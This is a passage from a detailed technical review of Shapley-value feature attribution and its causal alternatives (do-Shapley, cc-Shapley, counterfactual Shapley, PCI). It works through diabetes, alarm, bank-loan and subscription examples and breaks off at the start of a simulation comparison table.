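Jung and colleagues also prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure that meets four conditions. The first three are that the shares add up to the effect of forcing all the features, that a feature with no effect on the outcome gets zero, and that features with equal effects get equal shares. The fourth is that the sum of the shares of any group of features approximates the effect of forcing that group. The theorem looks stronger than Shapley's own result because it does not assume a value function in advance. But the fourth condition is stated in terms of E[Y | do(x_S)], so a supporter of conditional SHAP would reject the conditions.

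### Coalitions with the same effect

Suppose education affects loan repayment only by raising income. Once we force income to a given level, forcing education as well doesn't change repayment, so the coalitions {income} and {education, income} have the same value. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) describes how to save time by storing such values instead of recomputing them.

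Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, sort all the coalitions into classes with the same effect. The smallest coalition in a class contains only features that have a route to the outcome past the other forced features. The largest also contains every feature whose routes to the outcome all run through forced ones. Shapley's formula then becomes

φᵢ = Σ v(c) wᵢ(c)

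where the sum runs over the classes c, and wᵢ(c) adds up the positive and negative weights of all the coalitions in the class. To find the classes, the algorithm starts with every feature forced and releases one unblocked feature at a time.

How much computation the method saves depends on the graph. If ten features form a single chain that ends in the outcome, only the last forced feature matters, so there are 11 classes instead of 1,024 coalitions. If each of the ten has its own arrow to the outcome, every coalition is its own class and the method saves nothing. On real datasets, Witter and colleagues found that the number of classes usually fell between these extremes. But they learned the graphs from data, and a learned graph that misses some arrows will make the calculation look easier than it is.

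When there are too many classes to evaluate, their estimator samples distinct classes, so it avoids coalitions equivalent to ones it has already tried. When it can evaluate nearly all the classes, its error can be several orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier estimators. They also prove that if the data determine the effect of forcing each feature alone, the data determine the effects of all the coalitions, which simplifies the check on hidden causes. This is useful progress on computation, but the values are exact only for the causal model that the analyst supplies.

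### How breakfast seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe start from a different problem, which arises when the outcome is a cause of the features. In their breakfast example, the patient was supposed to fast before the blood glucose test, and the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Fifteen percent of patients do. Carbohydrate averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, whether or not the patient has diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

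Glucose is a collider here, since breakfast and diabetes both raise it. Breakfast alone doesn't help us predict diabetes, but it helps a lot once we know the glucose reading. If the reading is 130 and we don't know about breakfast, we would put the risk of diabetes at 18 percent. The risk is almost zero if the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, because the breakfast explains the reading, but over 99 percent if the patient ate only 20 grams.

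With two features, the conditional SHAP value for breakfast is the average of what breakfast adds to the prediction when it is included first, which is nothing, and what it adds after glucose. For the large breakfast, the second amount is a drop from 18 percent to almost zero, so the average is about −9 points. A perfect model would give the same value, so its negative sign does not come from bad training or too little data.

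Psychologists and statisticians have known about this pattern since the 1940s. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. Definitions of a suppressor sometimes contradict each other. Martin and Haufe define it as a feature connected to the outcome in the graph by a path that contains a collider.

One remedy is to assess each feature on its own, since a collider causes problems only when we hold it fixed. But this misses features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone is informative about the outcome. Martin and Haufe use the product of the two features as their example instead, and write that neither is informative alone. That is a mistake, because the product must be 0 if either feature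 is 0.

### Observing one feature and forcing the others

Their own solution, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), treats the feature under study differently from the rest. It observes that feature and forces the others:

φⱼ = Σ weight(S) × ( E[Y | xⱼ, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)] )

The sum runs over the groups S of other features, with Shapley's usual weights.

Breakfast's share comes from two comparisons. With nothing else known, the risk is 15 percent whatever the patient ate. With glucose forced to 130, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't link them, and the risk is again 15 percent whatever the patient ate. Breakfast's share is therefore zero. In general, observing a collider can open a path between two of its causes, but forcing its value cuts the arrows into it. This is why a feature with no open path to the outcome in the graph always gets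 zero.

Glucose keeps all its credit. When we study glucose, we force breakfast, and since nothing in the graph causes breakfast, forcing it is the same as observing it. The information about breakfast still sharpens the diagnosis, but it now counts only toward the share of glucose. For a patient with a reading of 130, the shares in percentage points are:

| Breakfast | Risk of diabetes | Conditional SHAP: breakfast | Conditional SHAP: glucose | cc-Shapley: breakfast | cc-Shapley: glucose |
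|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 99.4% | +40.8 | +43.6 | 0 | +43.6 |
| 100 g | 0.04% | −8.8 | −6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |

The conditional shares add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average of 15 percent, but the cc-Shapley values do not, and for the small breakfast they leave out almost half of it. Martin and Haufe accept this because the formula can't treat all features alike and still exclude suppressors. Users familiar with SHAP charts, where the bars add up to the prediction, would need a warning.

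### Random graphs, body weight and proteins

To check the theory more widely, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models, each with eight features and an outcome. In each model, they measured how strongly one feature predicted the outcome by itself, when they also observed a second feature, and when they forced the second feature instead. If the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's coefficient a lot, while forcing it did not change the coefficient.

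An algorithm called DirectLiNGAM recovered the graphs from the data, so the experiment also shows that cc-Shapley can work without expert knowledge. But the conditions were ideal for that algorithm because all relationships were linear, the noise was not normally distributed and there were no hidden common causes. The experiment also covered only one other feature at a time, not full cc-Shapley values.

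Another simulated example uses fasting glucose, average blood sugar over a longer period, and body mass index (BMI) as features. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise the two sugar measurements. Under ordinary Shapley values, however, a high BMI appears to lower the risk. This is because, when two patients have the same blood sugar, the heavier patient's BMI explains part of it, which leaves less for diabetes to explain.

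Forcing the sugar measurements removes this effect. Neither measurement influences BMI or diabetes, so every comparison in the formula gives the same result as BMI alone. In the simulation, the risk is about 27 percent at a BMI of 35, compared with an average of about 13 percent, so BMI gets roughly +14 points. This case is more worrying than breakfast. Everyone knows that one breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes, but a researcher might believe the wrong sign for a less familiar risk factor.

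The real data came from a study of proteins in single cells, for which biologists have a fairly well-established causal graph. Martin and Haufe used seven proteins to explain the level of an eighth, PKA. Considered alone, higher levels of the protein PKC go with slightly higher PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC mixed or even negative relevance, while cc-Shapley kept it slightly positive. The graph connects PKC to PKA through several colliders, so collider bias is a plausible reason for the difference, but nobody knows the correct attributions. Martin and Haufe also computed both sets of values on records drawn from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements, so any error in that model affects both.

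### Evidence is not yet an effect

In cc-Shapley, the feature under study can get credit for any association with the outcome that does not come from observing a collider, even if the association is not a causal effect. For example, glucose gets credit although lowering the reading would not cure diabetes.

A common cause can even give the cc-Shapley value the wrong sign. In the streaming example, suppose usage and bugs are both features and a heavy user ran into a bug. Observing the bug alone raises the chance of renewal from 65 to 72 percent. Among customers forced to be heavy users, observing it lowers the chance from 82 to 80 percent. The bug's cc-Shapley value is the average of +7 and −2, or +2.5 points. Conditional SHAP with a perfect model gives the same value, because the outcome comes last and there is no collider to correct for. A company that took this value as advice would wrongly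 conclude that bugs help renewals. Forcing the bug lowers renewals in both comparisons, so its do-Shapley value is −3.5 points.

In the diabetes example, do-Shapley values have the opposite drawback. Neither forcing a patient's glucose to 130 nor forcing breakfast changes whether the patient has diabetes. The value function is 15 percent for every group of features, so each feature gets zero. This is the correct answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, but a doctor who wants to detect it would learn nothing. Jung and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the outcome to come last, and Witter and colleagues assign zero to any feature that does not lead to the outcome.

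Martin and Haufe found that other causal methods also have problems here. Asymmetric Shapley values do well on the breakfast example when the outcome replaces the model, but they become inconsistent when a third variable lies between the feature and the outcome. A feature that affects the outcome through this mediator comes first in the causal order and gets credit. But if the outcome affects the feature through the mediator, the mediator comes first and the feature gets no credit, although it may be just as informative. cc-Shapley always gives the feature some credit for the information it provides on its own.

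Therefore, cc-Shapley is clearly better for diagnosis, but only do-Shapley values are suitable for choosing an intervention. Many medical datasets include both causes and symptoms of a disease, so an analyst may need both methods.

### Explaining a single case

Do-Shapley values average over everyone, even when the analyst knows what happened to a particular person. Suppose a drug cures only patients with an unrecorded trait, which half of them have, and nobody recovers without the drug. Doctors give the drug to a random half of patients. Giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 25 to 50 percent, so the drug gets +25 points for every patient who took it. But a patient who took the drug and did not recover must lack the trait, so the drug made no difference for that patient.

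Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, build this information into the value function. They ask what would have happened to the same person if some of the features had taken other values. For a group of features Z, they define the natural total effect as

E[ Y(u) − Y_Z(u′)(u) ]

Here u stands for everything unrecorded about the person, and we average over the values of u that fit what we observed. The values Z(u′) come from a random member of the population. The counterfactual Shapley value of a feature is the amount it adds to this effect, averaged over all orders of adding the features. In the drug example, the drug's value is zero for the patient who did not recover. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, it is +50 points, because a random patient's treatment would have cured this person only half the time.

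The definition also handles outcomes with more than one sufficient cause. If it rained while the sprinkler was running, changing either one alone would have left the grass wet, so neither has an effect by itself. Changing both could have left the grass dry, and the two share the credit for that joint effect.

Lee and colleagues propose three conditions for a good explanation:

- **Causal admissibility.** A feature gets zero if, given what we observed, changing it could not have changed the outcome.
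- **Causal explanatory power.** A feature gets a nonzero share whenever some other admissible method would give it one. A weaker version allows rare exceptions.
- **Causal normality.** A more unusual cause gets more credit. In a forest fire, for example, people blame the lightning and not the oxygen, because oxygen is always there.

Their theorem proves that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three conditions, though only the weaker version of explanatory power. They report that no earlier method does. Admissibility alone excludes do-Shapley values, which credit the drug for a patient it could not help. It also excludes cc-Shapley, since changing a glucose reading could never change whether a patient has diabetes. However, the theorem shows only that the conditions are compatible, not that counterfactual Shapley values are the only way to meet them. A doctor who wants a diagnosis also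 has no reason to accept admissibility.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, treating a classifier's output as the outcome. In one dataset of handwritten digits, color was strongly related to the digit, but every zero was white, so changing its hue had no effect. One classifier received the images in color and another received them in gray. Conditional SHAP gave both classifiers the same attributions. Interventional Shapley values correctly assigned hue a value of zero for the gray classifier, but assigned it a nonzero value for the color classifier, even on images of white zeros. Only the counterfactual values were consistent with zero in both cases. A similar test with photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces gave similar results, but it used just 20 images of each of four kinds, and Lee and colleagues judged success by what they expected each classifier to do.

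### What no experiment can settle

Counterfactual values require more than a graph and good data. Suppose that in a large randomized trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, as do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the drug's counterfactual Shapley value is zero in the first case and +50 points in the second. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this general limit and report bounds instead of single numbers for some of their results, but here the bounds would be too wide to help the patient.

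A further assumption can narrow them. In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) define a causal measure of importance that was inspired by twin studies of heritability and does not use Shapley's formula. They assume, roughly, that people who would do better than others under one condition would also do better under any other. In the trial, this would rule out the possibility that the drug cures some people and harms others, so the drug would have no effect on anyone. A doctor could reasonably doubt this assumption.

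Even a perfect simulator does not fully answer the question. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the values to train programs that learn by trial and error, crediting each action with its effect on the final reward. The method can replay an episode with different actions, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. But when a different action leads to a new situation, the method needs a rule for which chance events would have happened there, and it draws them afresh. Applied to the trial, this rule would give the drug +25 points, halfway between the two earlier answers. That number is determined by the convention rather than the evidence, although the convention is sensible for training and the method learned well when rewards were noisy.

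### What the analyst has to supply

All of these methods need a causal graph of the features and the outcome, which is harder to provide than a graph of the features alone. The graph must show whether each feature is a cause or a consequence of the outcome, and that can be the question a researcher hopes to answer. For instance, poor sleep could cause low mood or result from it, and reversing the arrow between them would change a do-Shapley value from nonzero to zero.

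Hidden common causes are a second difficulty. Jung and colleagues allow some of them if the graph shows where they are. Martin and Haufe assume there are none, and they call the related assumption of unrelated noise terms "typically an oversimplification". Income, diet and genes affect so many medical measurements that few real datasets would meet that assumption.

cc-Shapley also requires a lot of estimation, because it compares two fitted models for each feature and each group of other features. That means 1,024 comparisons with eight features and more than ten million with 20. Martin and Haufe did not test faster approximations. The method is also hard to apply to images, because the same pixel can show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, so it has no fixed place in a causal graph.

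Finally, explaining the outcome leaves the deployed model unexplained. If the moving company's program rejected women because of the gender on their records, do-Shapley values for job performance would not reveal it, because the calculation never runs the program and would give the same values if the program were fair. An analyst can treat the program's decision as the outcome, as Jung and colleagues allow, but this leads back to causal Shapley values. Martin and Haufe suggest adding the prediction to the graph as a variable, but they show that this can reintroduce collider bias and prefer to leave the model out.

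## The view that Shapley attributions are the wrong tool for causes

Most of the disputes so far concern the value function v. Researchers replace it, sometimes add a causal graph, and then divide the result with Shapley's formula or a close variant. Other researchers doubt that dividing a prediction into shares is a good way to find causes at all. Some of their arguments apply to any such division, but some apply only to a particular value function.

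### Repairs that need further repairs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Marginal SHAP runs the model on off-manifold inputs. Conditional SHAP avoids them, but its values depend on which features the analyst lists, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

The earlier program outputs yes only for people who are old and have a high income, and its average output is 1/4. For someone who gets a yes, age and income each have a share of 3/8. If the data also list each income in a second currency, the conditional shares become 5/12 for age and 1/6 for each income column, or 1/3 for income in total. Age now looks more important than income, although the new column contains no new information. Age's share grows because age adds more when it comes after income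 in the ordering, and with two income columns, at least one is more likely to come before age. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree in this way if only one of them included a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

This argument doesn't affect marginal SHAP, which gives the extra column zero if the program never reads it. Asymmetric Shapley values can also repair the problem, but only if the analyst says which column is the source of the other. Kumar and colleagues complain more broadly that each repair creates a new difficulty, and that the analyst eventually has to reason about causes anyway. The later methods support this complaint, since they require causal graphs that the data can't supply. This is a strong objection to the hope that SHAP would find causes automatically, but it carries little weight when the analyst already has a good graph.

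Correlated features are a problem for other methods too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and able to order every pair. When x₂ is a copy of x₁, the programs f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same predictions on all real data, so a stable ranking must be the same for both. But a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f = x₁ and x₂ first for f = x₂.

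### Shares of a product

Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply to any value function. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and we want to explain its output of 1 for the input (10, 0.1). If either feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so each feature gets 1/2 under both marginal and conditional SHAP. Yet adding 0.1 to the second feature would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1 percent.

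They blame Shapley's condition about combining games, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". But dropping it wouldn't change the result here. The two features contribute equally to this game, so they must split the total equally if the shares add up to the total and equal contributors get equal shares. The example shows that a fair division of credit doesn't measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.

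Another objection is that SHAP may not make the comparison people want. According to research that Kumar and colleagues cite, people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP explains why the model gave this prediction rather than its average one, but the average may be an outcome that nobody expects or that can't occur. For example, a program that outputs only 0 or 1 can have an average output of 1/4, which it never produces. Analysts can fix part of this by comparing a case with a chosen group, such as successful applicants, but each feature's share will still be an average over many comparisons, and the user may care about only one of them.

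Their example is a species of beetle that grows long wings if it is warm and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause, since neither mutation is necessary. Comparing a warm beetle that has both mutations with a cool one that has neither gives the same game as the glove market, so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This matches the common-sense view that the temperature matters most. If the warm beetle has only one mutation, though, that mutation and the temperature get 1/2 each, so the temperature no longer ranks first.

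A simpler example shows how SHAP can mislead when used for advice. Suppose a score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so x gets a share of +2. The score peaks at x = 1, but this person might take the positive share as a reason to raise x further. Choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP can't help, because they are identical when there is only one feature.

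### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a theorem. Imagine a user who wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases near its actual value. The user sees only the attributions and answers by some rule, which may involve chance. Let the rule's sensitivity be its lowest probability of answering "rises" among all the models that rise in a particular way, and its specificity the lowest probability of answering "falls" among all those that fall in a particular way. The theorem is

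sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1. The same limit holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as changing and not changing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function and distribution. The theorem also requires that some of the background data lie outside the neighborhood that interests the user, and that the possible models include ones that behave as specified inside the neighborhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the requirement on models.

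For a small example, let a program score applicants by a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and consider an applicant with x = 5. Below 6, the score equals x. The SHAP value is 5 minus the average score, so it depends on what the program does above 6:

| Score for x above 6 | Average score | SHAP value at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3.5 per unit, to 20 | 7 | −2 |
| Rises by 1 per unit, to 10 | 5 | 0 |
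| Falls by 1.5 per unit, to 0 | 3 | +2 |

All three programs score this applicant and similar applicants in the same way, yet the SHAP value is negative in one, zero in another and positive in the third. Replacing x with 10 − x in each program leaves the three SHAP values unchanged, but the score now falls as x increases near 5. So none of these values can show whether a higher x would help.

The problem comes from completeness, not from averaging over orders. Shares that must add up to the prediction's distance from an average depend on how the model treats people unlike the applicant. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, has the same problem. When features are correlated, conditional SHAP isn't linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because one feature's share can then depend on another's coefficient. Conditional SHAP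 still fails in the example, where it equals marginal SHAP.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which real models might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of the curves.

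They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 records from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They asked whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every test. Simpler methods, such as LIME or the slope of the model, sometimes did much better on the tables, but all methods were close to chance on the images.

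The first question was an unfair test of SHAP. Predicting a rise whenever the attribution is above some threshold fails even for a linear model. If income has a positive coefficient, everyone with a below-average income gets a negative attribution, although more income would raise their score. A user who knew this could divide the attribution by the income's difference from the average to recover the coefficient. The question about sensitivity used only the size of the attribution, so SHAP's poor results there are better evidence against it.

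Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times near the case in question. Suppose a model has ten features and its output can't change faster than its inputs. If changing the features by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. This is a good option for anyone with access to the model, though the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

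Defenders of the model-level reading can accept all of this, since they claim only that a marginal SHAP value is an average of many effects. But the theorem rules out a common way of using these values. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, though large effects that cancel out can also produce a value near zero.

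### The silent alarm

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to criticize SHAP. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

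*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features, which could describe an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if it is unmuted and exactly one sensor detects movement. Three of the 16 combinations set it off, so the average output is 3/16 if all combinations are equally likely. We want to explain why the alarm is silent when it is unmuted and no sensor detects movement.

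Three quiet sensors guarantee silence, whatever the position of the switch. No smaller set does, because the alarm could sound if we left out any one of the sensors. The sensors are therefore relevant and the switch is not. To find the switch's SHAP value, we compare the chance of an alarm before and after learning that it is unmuted:

| Sensors known to be quiet | Chance of an alarm | Chance if also unmuted | Added by the switch |
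|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three sensors, so its share is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The shares must add up to −3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each sensor. The irrelevant switch therefore has the largest share in absolute terms. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP both give this result.

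Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features whose output is not constant. In 62 percent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature ranks above all the others for at least one input. These figures make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. As a share of all inputs across these functions, the figures are 10 percent and 0.16 percent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features.

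A defender of SHAP can reject this definition of relevance. The switch makes no difference once we know that the sensors are quiet, but SHAP measures how each feature moves the prediction away from the average. An unmuted alarm is more likely to sound than an average one, so the switch gets a positive value. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that this does not justify the attribution, because the switch neither causes the silence nor could end it. They are right about this particular silence, but a SHAP value also covers situations in which the sensors might not be quiet, so the two sides are answering different questions.

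The logical definition has its own weaknesses. It is all-or-nothing, so a feature that matters in one combination of values out of a million counts as just as relevant as one that matters in half of them. It also requires a guarantee to hold for every combination, including those that never occur.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives another example, which is harder to dismiss. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the output changes only if x₁ changes. Yet x₁ contributes 1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero, while x₂ gets 1/4. A reader could not tell from these values that the output depends on x₁. Later work by the same group found continuous and differentiable models with the same problem.

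### Averages or guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues do not blame Shapley's formula. They keep it and replace the value function with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For a numerical model, a guarantee means the output stays within a chosen distance of the original output. In the alarm example, the three sensors have a value of 1 only when taken together, so each gets 1/3 and the switch gets zero. In the other example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets zero. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

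This answers the logical criticism but discards information. Corrected scores are never negative, and they don't measure how far a feature moved the prediction. They can also be much harder to compute. For one class of logical circuits, computing ordinary SHAP values takes polynomial time, while computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

A version that needs less computation runs the SHAP software on a yes-or-no output, whether the prediction stays the same, instead of the model's original output. In tests on six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and this version did so for none. But it still uses averages, so it can't guarantee that it will avoid this error on other models.

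Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee could still fail on an unsampled case. They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset of irises but below 0.5 for eight of the eleven datasets, including zero for handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which overstates the disagreement on the smallest datasets. Because the programs estimate different quantities, a low overlap doesn't show which one is better.

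An earlier test by Huang and Marques-Silva is more worrying for users of the SHAP package. They compared the package's rankings with exact Shapley values for 3,200 inputs, and the two matched completely for only 113. The mismatches were estimation errors, since both calculations used the same definition and uniformly distributed data.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that these results call into question the conclusions of thousands of papers. Researchers who use SHAP have replied by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries reported in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this reply and answer that popularity doesn't establish rigor. That is true, but a discovery confirmed by a later experiment doesn't depend on the SHAP value that suggested it. The criticism is more serious when the SHAP value is the only evidence.

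### Why did the bank refuse Alice?

Theories of actual causation concern what caused one particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that type. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compared SHAP with a score based on such a theory and found the two somewhat correlated, though they rest on different principles. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues develop a score called probabilistic causal impact (PCI).

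They imagine a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women without checking theirs. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Most people would blame her gender, because the bank never looked at her credit. But the bank lends only to men with good credit, so its policy, as a function of gender and credit, has the same form as the program that requires old age and a high income. If half of the applicants are men and, independently, half have good credit, Alice's gender and credit each get an attribution of −1/8.

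Because the two features are independent, causal Shapley values give the same answer. So do the counterfactual Shapley values of Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, despite the theorem that they give no credit to features that could not have changed the outcome. This is an objection to the Shapley form, which requires equal contributors to get equal shares. However, no method that treated the two features alike could do better using only the bank's inputs and decisions. Blaming gender alone requires knowledge of the step in between.

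Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause uses that step. A feature is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they were. (If several features have to change together, the set must be as small as possible.) Alice did not fail a credit check. If we keep that fact and make her a man, the bank approves the loan. Changing her credit would not change the outcome, whichever facts we kept, so only her gender is a cause. This matches intuition, but the imagined applicant is a man with bad credit who did not fail the check, which is impossible under the bank's rules. Actual causation can therefore rely on impossible cases, as marginal SHAP does.

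Checking every set of facts that could be held fixed quickly becomes infeasible, so PCI samples these sets, along with possible causes and alternative values. For each sample, it tests whether the outcome would have persisted with the actual values and whether it would have changed with the alternatives, then averages the results into a score. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when a candidate is an actual cause.

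They also add chance to the bank's policy. The bank now checks the credit of 20 percent of women and 90 percent of men, approves 5 percent of the men who fail, and refuses 10 percent of the women who pass. Alice's chance of a loan is zero, compared with an average of 28 percent. SHAP attributes about −17 percentage points to her credit and −11 to her gender. PCI also ranks credit first when no facts are kept fixed, but ranks gender first when some are.

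In their comparison of methods, Urbaniak and colleagues rate SHAP as not causal and causal Shapley values as partly causal. They criticize both for not accounting for which causal routes were active in the particular case. This criticism is fair in Alice's case, but they chose the criteria for the comparison, and PCI is the only method in it that meets them all.

PCI agreed with actual causation on all ten checks in a synthetic model. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because PCI builds on that theory. The results on speed are more informative. Exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI identified the correct causes 85 percent of the time with 89 variables. In a simulated epidemic, PCI assigned a lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, whereas changing one measure at a time could not separate their effects. In a property valuation model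 trained on millions of records, SHAP concentrated the credit on a few variables late in the causal chain, while PCI spread it over their causes. Nobody knows the correct shares for that model, so this result shows only that the methods differ.

Like counterfactual Shapley values, PCI requires more than a causal graph and good data. Sampling can miss a rare set of facts that would reveal a cause. The analyst also decides which facts PCI may keep fixed, and in Alice's case this choice determines whether her gender or her credit comes first.

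## Whether SHAP values track the effects of real interventions

An experiment can check whether a SHAP value matches a feature's effect in the world. Few companies or hospitals can experiment on every feature they record, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers can set a simulated feature to a new value, rerun the simulation and see how much the outcome changes.

### A simulated subscription business

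The SHAP project's own documentation includes a test of this kind. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and two colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription service and train a model to predict who will renew. The model receives eight features, but not how much each customer needs the product or how many bugs each ran into.

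By SHAP, the three most important features are the discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported. All three are misleading as a guide to action:

| Feature | What SHAP suggests | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raises it | None | People who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Lowers it | Raises it slightly | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers with less need |
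| Ad spending | Raises it | None | The company advertises more to active users and after upgrades |
| Sales calls | Raises it a little | Raises it more | The model credits other customer interactions instead |
| Regional economy | Raises it | Raises it | No difference |

A finance team that only wants to forecast revenue can ignore this, since customers who report bugs do renew more often. But a manager who wants more renewals might cut discounts, which would reduce renewals.

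The simulation's code shows why the discount gets the wrong sign. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50 percent adds about 0.18 to the log odds of renewal, while one more unit of need, roughly a standard deviation, adds about 1.26. The discount depends as much on need as on chance, so in the model a large discount is mainly a proxy for low need.

Dillon and colleagues then try double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. It trains one model to predict ad spending from the other features and a second to predict renewal from the same features. It then checks whether the unpredicted part of ad spending is related to the unpredicted part of renewal. The method correctly finds no evidence that ads affect renewal (p = 0.85). But it reports a large negative effect for discounts, because it can't adjust for a need that nobody recorded.

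Sales calls require a different remedy. Only about an eighth of a call's effect on renewal is direct. The rest comes from the interactions the call leads to and from an increase in the customer's need. The number of interactions nearly duplicates the number of calls and gets most of the credit in the model. When Dillon and colleagues train a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values come closer to the true effect.

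They advise analysts who are unsure whether to control for a feature to do so. They argue that leaving out a confounder can create a false effect, while controlling for too much tends to hide or split a real one. This works in their simulation because renewal, the outcome, comes after all the features. If the data include a consequence of the outcome, controlling for it can also create a false effect. Controlling for blood glucose, for example, made breakfast look protective against diabetes.

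### Five small causal structures

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, made this kind of check on thousands of simulated datasets. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define its effect as

τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / (standard deviation of Y)

An effect of 1.2 therefore means that raising the feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above it raises the outcome by 1.2 standard deviations.

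FADO is also the name of their own method, a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates the effects of all the features at once, without needing a causal graph from the user. They trained it on simulated tables whose true effects they could calculate.

The first comparison of methods used five small structures, with 50 random versions of each. The correlation-based estimate equals twice the correlation between the feature and the outcome, and is correct in a linear model without confounding.

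| Structure | Feature | True effect | Estimate from correlation | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
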